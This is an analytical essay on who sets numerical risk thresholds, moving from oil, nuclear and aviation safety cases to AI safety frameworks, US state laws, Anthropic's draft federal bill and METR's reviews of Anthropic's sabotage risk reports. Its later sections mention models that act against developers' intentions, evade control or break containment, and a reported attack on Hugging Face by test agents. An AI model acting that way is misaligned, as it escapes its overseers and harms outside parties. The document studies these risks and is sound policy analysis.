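A limit that influences design can also become a target, and engineers may then neglect safety benefits that the calculation leaves out. Abrahamsen and colleagues give the example of extra shut-off valves. Each valve could leak, so adding one raises the calculated risk. But extra valves can also simplify maintenance by reducing the number of steps that workers must do in the right order to avoid a leak. The usual analysis largely misses this benefit, so a team trying to stay below a limit may leave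 the valves out.

Another problem is that the analysis often arrives too late. A consultant sends it to the engineering company for approval, and the company then sends it to the operator, who may already have made the decision the analysis was supposed to inform. An industry working group convened by Norsk olje og gass (2015) wanted risk analysis to shift from calculating a risk level and checking it against criteria to supporting decisions as they arise. Abrahamsen and colleagues report that matters have improved, partly because some analysts now work within the design teams.

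A numerical criterion makes it easy for a regulator to note that the result is below the limit and stop there, which suits the company as well. Abrahamsen and colleagues consider such a check nearly meaningless unless the regulator also examines the reasons for the criterion and the assumptions behind the result. Even the official limit is open to interpretation, because people disagree about what counts as a main safety function and what kind of probability the 1 in 10,000 refers to.

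None of this establishes that Norwegian officials are anchored. They may defer to a company's criterion because the regulations give the company the job of setting it. The evaluations don't record what risk the officials themselves considered tolerable, or whether this changed after they saw the company's figure, and researchers would need to know both to detect anchoring.

### Proposals to change the Norwegian rules

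The evaluations disagree about how to fix this. Abrahamsen and colleagues recommend that, if Norway keeps its present system, it consider making companies justify the form and level of their criteria, and review which criteria the authorities should set themselves. They would also restrict numerical limits to activities that engineers understand fairly well. For new problems, where experience is limited, they think calculated risks and limits help little, and that companies should concentrate on learning more and on designs that can withstand unexpected events.

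Vinnem prefers to make numerical limits stricter and advises against replacing them with a general duty to reduce risk, pointing out that companies face growing pressure to cut costs. He proposes that operators include their criteria in the development plan they submit for each new project. The authorities could then refuse a plan whose criteria were too weak, which would give companies a reason to propose stricter ones.

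Aven, Metcalfe and colleagues (2023), in *Risikoakseptkriterier*, compare four options for the regulator. The first drops the requirement for numerical criteria. In the second, the authorities set some criteria and operators don't have to set any. The third keeps the current system but improves its methods and requires reasons for each criterion. In the fourth, based on Vinnem's proposal, the authorities set explicit requirements for the level of companies' criteria, and the criteria become stricter over time. Havtil, which published this evaluation in 2024, says all four have advantages and disadvantages.

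Vinnem's proposal might increase the risk of anchoring. At present, an official can leave the choice of criterion to the company. Under his proposal, the official would read the company's number and its arguments for it, then have to judge whether the number was acceptable. The fourth option could avoid this if the authorities published the required level before companies submitted their plans. If they waited until afterwards, the companies' proposals could influence the official level too.

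### British nuclear regulation

Britain chose its numbers more publicly. After an inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B reactor, the Health and Safety Executive published *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1988, revised 1992). It distinguished unacceptable risks, risks that are tolerable if the operator has reduced them far enough, and risks low enough to be broadly acceptable.

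The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) applies this idea in its *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), which guide inspectors when they review a safety case. For each kind of risk, the principles usually give two figures: a "basic safety level", which a new facility should at least meet, and a much stricter "basic safety objective", which represents modern expectations. The table shows some of these figures, with radiation doses in millisieverts (mSv).

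| Risk | Basic safety level | Basic safety objective |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly dose to a radiation worker in normal operation | 20 mSv | 1 mSv |
| Yearly dose to a person off the site in normal operation | 1 mSv | 0.02 mSv |
| Yearly probability that accidents kill a given person on the site | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Yearly probability that accidents kill a given person off the site | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
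| Yearly probability of an accident that kills 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

The 20 and 1 mSv doses in the table's first column are also legal limits. The other figures are guidance, and meeting them is not enough on its own. British law requires operators to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", which regulators usually express as "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal explained that this means weighing the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avoid it. An employer may decline a safety measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

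Suppose a reactor has a 1 in a million chance each year of an accident that would cause £20 billion of harm. A new cooling system would halve that chance and cost £2 million. It would prevent an expected £10,000 of harm a year, or £400,000 over 40 years before discounting. The cost is five times the benefit, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the system. To leave it out under the ALARP duty, the operator also has to show that a ratio of five is grossly disproportionate. The law sets no fixed ratio, and whether five is enough may depend on the severity of the accident and the uncertainty in the calculation.

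When a safety case meets the basic safety level but not the objective, inspectors ask what else the operator could reasonably do. When it meets the objective, they need not seek further improvements and can concentrate on whether the arguments are valid. Even then, the operator is legally required to make any further improvement that is reasonably practicable.

Inspectors also examine how a design achieves its risk figures. In 2009, the British regulator and its French and Finnish counterparts objected that the safety systems of the EPR, a French reactor design, were not independent enough of its ordinary control systems. For Britain, the designers added a backup safety system that did not use computers. A reviewer who only compared the total risk with a limit could easily have missed this weakness, because a calculation that treats connected systems as independent underestimates the chance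 that they fail together.

Abrahamsen and colleagues question a broadly acceptable band based on probability alone. An operator may calculate a very low probability because it knows too little about what could go wrong. They also warn that companies often try to show gross disproportion with a standard cost-benefit analysis, which shifts attention from protection to expected costs and gains.

Publishing the threshold in advance prevents an operator from proposing the first number, but the published number could itself act as an anchor. Legal caps on damages increased awards in some experiments, and an inspector might similarly accept a risk too readily because it falls just below the basic safety level. The objective gives the inspector a second, much lower reference point. Experiments on competing anchors have produced inconsistent results, so we can't assume that the effects of the two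 numbers cancel out.

Officials may not have derived a public threshold independently. For risks from chemical plants and similar sites, the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* (2009) found that European practice had converged on limits for major accidents as well as for the risk to each individual. The limit for accidents that kill one person was 1 in 1,000 per year, and it fell by a factor of 100 for each tenfold increase in deaths. For an accident that kills 100 people, the limit was therefore 1 in 10 million per year, the same as the British nuclear objective. This agreement could come from similar reasoning or from copying. Nearly identical criteria, like those of the Norwegian companies, can therefore also arise when regulators choose the number.

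Under either regime, the operator normally supplies the risk estimate. A British inspector who already has a threshold still reads the operator's estimate of, say, 3 in 10 million, and anchoring on that estimate could be just as harmful as anchoring on an operator's threshold.

### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that fuel had most probably escaped and ignited on a hot-air duct, a danger that had been present in the design for decades.

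BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss. Because the Nimrod had flown successfully for 30 years, the people involved widely assumed it was safe and treated the safety case as paperwork to document that conclusion.

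At a meeting in 2004, BAE Systems presented its work as complete and said that the aircraft could be deemed acceptably safe to operate. It did not mention that it had left more than 40 percent of the hazards "open" and more than 30 percent "unclassified". Many entries contained only a vague recommendation for further work. The reviewers, who were the ministry's project team and its independent adviser, QinetiQ, therefore received BAE's conclusion without knowing how much of the analysis was unfinished, which was the most important fact about the document.

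Anchoring seems likely in that setting. A reviewer who starts from "acceptably safe" may look mainly for evidence that supports it, and there is plenty in 30 years of service. Thirty years without a loss from a particular kind of fire is some reassurance, but less than it seems. If the whole fleet had a 1 in 50 chance of such a loss each year, it would still have a 55 percent chance of going 30 years without one.

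Inattention and weak oversight are a simpler explanation for much of the failure. QinetiQ supported BAE Systems' work without reading its reports, so it could hardly have misjudged the evidence in them. The ministry's project team had delegated management of the safety case to a relatively junior person without adequate oversight. Haddon-Cave also described years of cuts and reorganisation in the ministry that distracted people from airworthiness. A team with more time might have asked for the list of open hazards even if it started from the same assumption.

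The developer and its reviewers also believed the aircraft was safe before anyone wrote the safety case, so hiding BAE Systems' conclusion from the reviewers would not have removed that belief. Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that people would begin by looking for dangers.

### The Boeing 737 MAX certification

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both accidents, a faulty reading from one sensor activated MCAS, software that moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. When the pilots countered this movement, MCAS activated again.

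The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) already had public numerical standards for such failures, with stricter limits for failures that have worse effects. The probability per flight-hour may be up to about 1 in 100,000 for "major" failures, 1 in 10 million for "hazardous" ones, and 1 in a billion for "catastrophic" ones. The manufacturer classifies each failure, which determines the limit that applies and how thorough the analysis must be.

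Boeing classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019), this classification depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it using the controls and an existing procedure. The final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) gives the assumed response time as four seconds, which was consistent with FAA guidance.

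The choice of category changed the limit by a factor of 10,000. For a fleet that flies a million hours a year, the limit for major failures would allow ten a year, while the limit for catastrophic failures would allow one every thousand years. A developer can thus accept every number in the regulator's standard and still in effect choose a laxer threshold by claiming that the consequences of failure are less severe.

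The FAA lacked information that might have changed the classification. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. The House committee found that Boeing had not told the FAA. Boeing's simulator tests for the hazard assessment also did not reproduce the sensor failure together with all the warnings it would trigger. In the accidents, pilots had to interpret several alerts at once, which made it harder to recognise what was moving the nose down.

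Boeing also increased the stabiliser movement in one MCAS activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees during development. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), an inquiry by the FAA and aviation authorities from other countries, found that the company had not updated all its certification documents to reflect such changes. Different groups within the FAA received information about MCAS in fragments, so they had difficulty understanding what the whole system could do.

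Anchoring may have contributed. An engineer who reads "major" and "four seconds" at the start of an assessment might find it easy to imagine a pilot who reacts that quickly. But the classification also acted as a default. Because Boeing had called the failure major, its analysis could be less rigorous than for a catastrophic failure, and the FAA had less reason to examine it. An official who would have disagreed with the classification might therefore never have looked at it.

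Delegation made that more likely. US law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to do certification work on its behalf. According to the Department of Transportation's inspector general, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing by November 2016. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had a few dozen staff, while about 1,500 Boeing employees worked under the delegation. We cannot use the official inquiries to separate the effect of seeing Boeing's classification from the effects of missing test results and too few people to check the classification.

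### Separating the number from the rest of the regime

When Norwegian companies set their own risk thresholds, they chose lax ones, kept them for decades and used them mainly to confirm that their designs were acceptable. British nuclear operators cannot obtain a laxer threshold by proposing one, and the ALARP duty gives inspectors a reason to ask for further risk reductions after the operator has met the basic level. But this comparison doesn't show that British inspectors judge risk more independently.

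The two regimes differ in too many other ways to attribute the contrast to who set the threshold. A few nuclear sites operate under detailed licences, while Norwegian rules cover many installations and rely heavily on companies to control themselves. Norway also requires companies to reduce risk further after they have met their criteria. Vinnem argues that this duty gets less attention than it does in Britain, perhaps because Norwegian companies do not have to document it in the same way. Different documentation rules could therefore produce much of the contrast.

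Accident records can't settle the matter. Suppose 15 British nuclear sites had each operated for 50 years at the limit of a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 100 people. The expected number of such accidents would be 0.0075. Even if the true risk had been ten times the limit, there would have been a 93 percent chance of no accident. The fall in deaths on Norwegian installations is easier to measure, but Vinnem notes in his slides that neither his report nor the 2020 evaluation examined which measures produced the good results.

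Haugen (2021), in slides commenting on the 2020 evaluation, similarly complains that facts about whether a regime works are hard to obtain, so people rely largely on hypotheses about cause and effect. A rule change may take years to affect practice, and the industry will have changed in the meantime. He adds that many of the weaknesses in the evaluation concern risk management in general, not acceptance criteria as such.

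British offshore petroleum would be a better comparison with Norway than nuclear power is. After an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain introduced safety cases for offshore installations. Vinnem explains that the new rules borrowed heavily from Norwegian principles but did not require operators to set their own criteria. The regulator set an upper limit, and operators had to document the safety measures they had considered, including those they rejected.

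Researchers could compare the changes regulators requested to similar platforms that the same company operates in British and Norwegian waters. If the Norwegian regulator requested fewer changes only where the company's own criteria were laxer, that would suggest the criteria had influenced the review. To distinguish anchoring from deference, researchers would also need officials' estimates of tolerable risk, recorded before the officials read the company's criteria.

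## Developers' thresholds in AI frameworks, codes and laws

AI developers, like Norwegian oil companies, write their own safety criteria, and European and American rules mostly let them do so. But a 2025 assessment of twelve developers found none that stated what probability of disaster it would accept. California's legislators, however, set their own figures. Their law calls a risk catastrophic if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, later put the same figures in a draft federal law, so in this case a developer took its numbers from a law.

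### Twelve frameworks without a probability of harm

After a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twelve companies published safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying, measuring and limiting the worst risks of their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic. No company stated the maximum risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity.

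Three companies supplied part of such a threshold by putting numbers on severity. OpenAI considers harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Magic, a smaller developer, also defines severe harm partly in numbers. But a severity figure alone can't settle a review. Heron's main claim concerns attacks that kill at least 1,000 people. That is well above xAI's figure, but knowing this would not help the institute decide whether to tolerate a yearly probability of 4 in a million or 4 in 100.

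The low scores partly reflect a demanding benchmark. Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from a 2025 proposal by Campos and colleagues, and Campos also worked on the assessment. The absence of probabilities doesn't depend on the scoring, though, and anyone can check it by reading the frameworks. More importantly, the assessment covers the frameworks as they stood in 2025, and Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026. The assessment also leaves out documents about individual models, where a company might estimate a risk without committing to a limit.

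### What the other numbers measure

Most of the companies rely on capability thresholds, few of which are numerical. Stelling and colleagues scored eight of the twelve companies at 10 percent or less on quantitative thresholds, because phrases such as "meaningful uplift" don't specify how much help a model must give an attacker to meet the threshold. OpenAI has one of the more exact thresholds, for AI that speeds up AI research. A model crosses it by making a generation's worth of progress possible in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A reviewer could test whether a model has crossed this threshold, but would still have to work out how much danger such progress creates.

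A test pass rate is also different from a probability of harm, because it doesn't measure how often serious attempts occur. No company scored above 10 percent for numerical limits on safeguards, such as a maximum rate of successful jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards). xAI's framework of August 2025 does contain such a limit, an answer rate below 1 in 20 on requests the model is supposed to refuse. Heron's company expects one attempt in fifty to get past its safeguards and one serious attempt every fifty years. If serious attempts came every five years instead, the risk would rise from 4 to 40 in a million, but the safeguards' test results would not change.

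Companies can also remove a threshold that becomes inconvenient. xAI's draft framework included specific capability thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's cyberattack thresholds, and the final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. We don't know why xAI removed them. A reviewer who saw only the final version would not know that a stricter criterion had existed.

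Some criteria depend on what competitors do. The versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks in the assessment let the companies judge their safeguards partly against other developers'. If another developer had dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, on the grounds that it would add little to the total risk. Meta would stop development only if a model would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios.

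A reasonable argument for this approach is that withholding a model prevents little harm if attackers can get an equally dangerous one elsewhere. But small increases compound, so if ten developers in turn each raise the existing risk by 10%, the total grows to 2.6 times its original level, even though each can truthfully call its own contribution small. A reviewer who accepts such a comparison lets the least careful competitor set the standard, even if nobody has proposed a number.

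### Who can reject a developer's criteria

In the Seoul commitments, companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They could choose the type of threshold and were to consult their home governments as appropriate. The commitments are voluntary, so no reviewer can reject a threshold or penalise a company for lacking one. When Stelling and colleagues made their assessment, six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published a framework.

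The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The code's safety chapter requires each company to define and justify its own levels of risk, usually in terms of capabilities, but sets no acceptable probability of disaster. The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, can demand changes and fine companies that break the act. It has had these powers only since August 2026, so there has been little time for a disputed case.

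California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), signed in September 2025, made safety frameworks compulsory for the largest developers. The legislature noted in the act that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law applies to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk.

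The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of the risks from companies' internal use of their models, but the law does not let it reject a threshold. Only the attorney general can bring a case, for example if a company makes a misleading statement or breaks its own framework. Penalties are up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest companies covered. The state's first annual report on incidents is due in 2027, so there is little official information yet about how the law works in practice.

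New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties but cannot be enforced until it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment, published by the New York State Senate, requires companies to describe their thresholds "in detail" and sets a maximum penalty of $3 million for violations after the first. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law. The office can also make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and this power might give it more influence over the content of frameworks than California's officials have.

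Developers' thresholds can hardly anchor a verdict under California's law, because the legislature has already deferred to developers and no official has to decide whether a threshold is acceptable. Anchoring is a greater danger in Europe, where officials may have to judge whether a company's criteria are adequate without an official number for comparison, which British nuclear inspectors have before they open a safety case.

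### The route from California's law to Anthropic's bill

California's bill lowered its limit from more than 100 people to more than 50 between July and September 2025, according to two analyses for the California State Assembly. New York also began with 100, according to Best Law Firms' *New York’s RAISE Act’s Implications for AI Companies*. The table shows how the figures changed.

| Text | People | Damage | What the figures do |
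|---|---|---|---|
| California bill, July 2025 | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | Over $1 billion | Define catastrophic risk |
| California law, September 2025 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | Over $1 billion | Define catastrophic risk |
| New York's original act, 2025 | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | Define critical harm |
| New York's final act, March 2026 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | Over $1 billion | Define catastrophic risk |
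| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | Over $1 billion | Allow the government to seek a ban on a model |

California's law came more than a year before reports of Anthropic's draft, and Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, has written that the company took the threshold directly from California law. This rules out the simplest account, in which a company invents a number and legislators then adopt something close to it.

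The order doesn't prove that developers had no influence on the original figures. Anthropic supported SB 53 in September 2025, before the governor signed it, calling it a possible good starting point for national rules, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. We don't know who asked California to change 100 to 50, or whether any company proposed either figure. xAI's published figures of 100 deaths and $1 billion are close to those in the July version of the bill, but we can't tell from the resemblance alone whether one came from the other or both came from an earlier source.

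New York probably changed its figure from 100 to 50, the same as California's, because it adopted California's wording, without separately judging how many casualties should count as a catastrophe. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the governor had threatened to veto the bill or replace its entire text with California's law. The compromise replaced much of the text and kept some of New York's provisions. These negotiations suggest a simpler explanation for the matching figures than extreme anchoring.

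The original New York act also barred developers from releasing models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The final version relies on publication, reporting and penalties instead. Its number looks stricter, but its control over releases is weaker, which readers would miss if they compared only the figures.

Changing the severity figure from 100 to 50 made it twice as strict. By contrast, the probabilities that existing standards accept for accidents that kill 1,000 people differ by a factor of 100,000. California's law requires a "foreseeable and material" risk but does not specify the probability at which a risk becomes material. Two reviewers could agree on the figure of 50 people and still reach opposite verdicts on Heron if one considers 4 in a million material and the other does not.

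The figures may also last longer than intended. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This requirement does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so the law provides for no regular review of its thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion.

### Criticism of the bill and Anthropic's reply

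CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, relaying a Politico report of 16 October 2026, describes a draft bill under which independent evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would periodically examine developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control would have 72 hours after completing the assessment to tell the department. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other federal agency could suspend a model's development or use.

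In November, the law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), still described the text as an early, private draft, one of several proposals before Congress. We can't yet tell from the draft whether a developer's number influences federal law. So far, a developer has offered legislators a number that they could also have found in California's law.

Critics object mainly that the threshold is too high. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) says that the government could not intervene against a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, and that the bill leaves out harms such as fraud. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) makes the same point with the example of a model that would kill 49 people and cause $999 million in damage. Any limit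 has awkward cases just below it, so the example doesn't support a particular lower number, but it does raise the question of why a government should need to expect 50 casualties before it can ask a court for help.

The figure serves a different purpose in each text. In California, it determines which risks a company has to plan for and report on, so a high figure limits paperwork. In Anthropic's draft, the same figure limits the government's power to stop a dangerous model. Legislators would have to weigh different advantages and drawbacks when setting a figure for that purpose.

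Suppose that suspending a model for a month would cost society $50 million. If the model has a 50 percent chance of causing $400 million in damage, the expected loss is $200 million, so a suspension would be worthwhile, but the damage is below the draft's threshold. If the model instead has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $2 billion in damage, the damage meets the threshold, but a suspension would cost 25 times the expected loss of $2 million. A judge might refuse to order a suspension in the second case because the risk was not "imminent", but would then be relying on an unstated probability. This calculation counts only expected money, and a government might reasonably pay more to avoid an irreversible disaster.

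In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger thezvi objects that the draft bill would override important state laws in return for weak enforcement. He also quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who calls the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in summer 2026. Bullock sees its main weaknesses in the powers to make rules and to shut models down in an emergency, but says people who take safety seriously might still want to limit those powers if they did not trust the president to use them responsibly.

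An Anthropic spokesperson defended the bill as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. In a reply that thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Cimino argued that the threshold would not absolve companies of liability or restrict the government's other tools for protecting the public. He also conceded that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds" so that the national standard would be as strong as possible.

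Cimino writes that the government would keep its national security powers and export controls. This is hard to reconcile with the reported ban on suspensions by other agencies, and those tools may not help against a model whose danger is domestic and falls below the threshold.

thezvi responds that the threshold was always a compromise between people who wanted it lower and companies that wanted it higher, and that recent incidents have changed what legislators should accept. He points to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by agents that OpenAI was testing. The attack did not cause 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so he thinks it would have triggered nothing. This goes too far, because the draft's threshold concerns the harm a model might cause, and a small incident can be evidence of a larger risk. Cimino also notes that the draft requires developers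 to report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. But the department would still have to persuade a judge that the larger harm was imminent.

thezvi also worries that the draft could serve as a "template or anchor" in Congress. That is plausible even though Anthropic copied the figures, since a number that appears in both an existing law and an industry proposal may seem well established. Congress would have two apparently separate reasons to choose it, although one of them is a copy of the other.

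### Who should choose the number

Koessler and colleagues favour having regulators set the thresholds. The criteria that Stelling and colleagues adapted from Campos and colleagues expect developers to define their own risk tolerance, seek outside guidance on it, and justify any departure from industry norms. Almost every company scored zero on both seeking guidance and justifying departures.

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of a wider group of experts in autumn 2024. Of the 379 people invited from government, business, universities and civil society, 166 took part. They rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and about 127 answered the questions about who should set thresholds.

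| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies | −0.03 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

The participants wanted companies to contribute to setting risk thresholds (1.12) but not to decide them. They agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence the choice of thresholds (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay below them (1.44). They also agreed that a lack of reliable risk estimates makes thresholds hard to apply (1.23). On average, they were neutral (0.00) on whether unreliable estimates are a reason to avoid a strict rule against releasing any system that exceeds a threshold.

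These figures are a useful guide to expert opinion but weak evidence of which arrangement works best. Fewer than half of the people invited took part, and Schuett and colleagues warn that the questions may have suggested that thresholds are desirable. The survey also took place before California passed its law and before most of the frameworks in the 2025 assessment took their present form. Members of a panel drawn from many groups could be anchored as easily as a regulator if a developer's proposal is the first thing they discuss.

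### The case for developers going first

The most unpopular arrangements in the survey resemble current practice, in which companies choose criteria and governments have not yet set a number. There is still a good argument for asking developers to state a probability now. Even if a company refuses to name one, its decisions about how many safeguards to install and when to release a model imply that it tolerates some level of risk. Stelling and colleagues point out that this tolerance is difficult for outsiders to examine if it is unstated, and that publishing it lets them see whether the company later relaxes it.

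Developers also know which safeguards are feasible and can publish a number long before a legislature agrees on one. If one company commits to a limit, others will find it harder to claim that doing so is impossible. The survey's participants rejected letting developers decide alone, but a developer could publish a number first without doing that, because a regulator could treat the number as a proposal.

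The first threshold a developer proposes could become the reference point for everyone else, and a regulator with no figure of its own may take years to notice if that threshold is lax. Comparing proposals from several developers would at least show how much the developers disagree, although all of them have a similar interest in a lax standard.

The American laws discourage developers from being the first to set a precise number. Suppose Heron's company writes a limit of 1 in 100,000 into its framework, later estimates the risk at 2 in 100,000 and releases the model anyway. California's attorney general could seek a penalty because the company broke its own rule. A competitor that promised only to keep risk "acceptable" could release an equally dangerous model with much less chance of a penalty.

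## What external reviews of AI risk reports and safety cases show

Since October 2025, outside experts have reviewed several AI developers' arguments that their models pose little risk. Most of the reviews are by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, and cover reports by Anthropic. The reviewers had no power to stop a release. Because the developers described the risk in words such as "very low" without giving a probability, the reviews can't show whether a developer's number influences a reviewer. They do show what the reviewers read and objected to before reaching a verdict.

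### METR's first review

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own, against its intentions, in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. The report works much like a safety case, and one of its supporting claims is that each of nine possible routes to catastrophe adds little risk.

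METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains how the nonprofit checked these claims. The official review began on 20 August 2025, when Anthropic sent a draft, although a few METR staff had already commented informally on earlier drafts. METR had some evidence of its own because it had previously tested the models' abilities for other purposes. But METR does not report writing down its own risk estimate before reading Anthropic's.

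Anthropic also gave METR private material: the unredacted report, a draft review by another team inside the company, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 was below one of its capability thresholds. METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions on which METR's own assessment would depend, such as that the company had not withheld anything essential about the model's abilities. To compare the answers with what employees believed, METR asked to interview people who had not seen them. By publication it had conducted one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies.

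Anthropic first said that a certain kind of training pressure on the model had been negligible. When METR asked for more information, the company investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR could not directly check some of the company's other answers, including its estimates of how much more computation had gone into the newer model.

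An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR calls an issue significant if it creates real doubt about a claim without affecting the report's main conclusion. The count may have fallen because Anthropic improved its report or because it persuaded METR to drop some objections. METR says that the final report addressed many of its points and that some of the remaining 12 issues were new. Readers have only the totals for the earlier version, so they can't check why each objection disappeared.

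METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but its summary calls the risk "low" while its detailed assessment calls it "very low". Two parties can agree on such words and still disagree about the risk. If Anthropic used "very low" for anything below 1 in 10,000 per year and METR used it for anything below 1 in 1,000, both could call a model's risk "very low" even if Anthropic put it at 1 in 20,000 and METR at 1 in 2,000. A regulator with a threshold of 1 in 5,000 would approve the model on Anthropic's estimate and refuse it on METR's.

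### The second review and its two versions

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, published in March 2026, concerns a similar claim about a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic sent METR its report on 11 February. METR asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points and returned a draft review two weeks later. It received a revised report on 3 March and reviewed that separately.

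METR published both reviews and recommends that readers use its review of the February version, because it covers the report as originally received. METR lists every issue it removed from its review of the revised version: two significant issues, six minor ones and one that private correspondence had already resolved. Two of the minor issues were complaints that Anthropic had not spelled out the reasoning behind a statement. This record makes it easier to tell whether issues were removed because the report improved or because the reviewer became more lenient, although the reviewer still decides whether a revision is good enough.

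METR seems to have learned from one exchange with Anthropic. Anthropic told METR privately that one of its experiments had methodological problems and that the model had probably performed less well than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that result, but also led it to expect slightly more undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments. A reviewer who simply drifted toward the company's conclusion would have had no reason to make the second adjustment.

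METR again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It found several of the supporting claims weak and was uncertain about one of the four main claims. It also wrote that it was confident partly because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A regulator deciding before a release wouldn't have that evidence and would depend more on the developer's argument than METR did.

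### The third review and the staff survey

The third review, published in May 2026, covers a different danger, which is that a model able to do researchers' work might speed up the development of AI or weapons faster than anyone could respond. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic judged there to be a very low risk that Opus 4.6 or any of its weaker models would cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of Anthropic's tests of this ability had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

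Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, summaries of its conversations with respondents, an internal review and some results from monitoring the pace of its research. METR began its review on 6 March, sent a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and delivered two final versions on 27 April. One assessed Anthropic's report as it stood, and the other assumed that the company would make certain corrections.

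The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. Eleven people chose "unlikely", the lowest available answer, defined as a chance below 50 percent. Three thought it likely and two thought it already possible. Anthropic contacted those five, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

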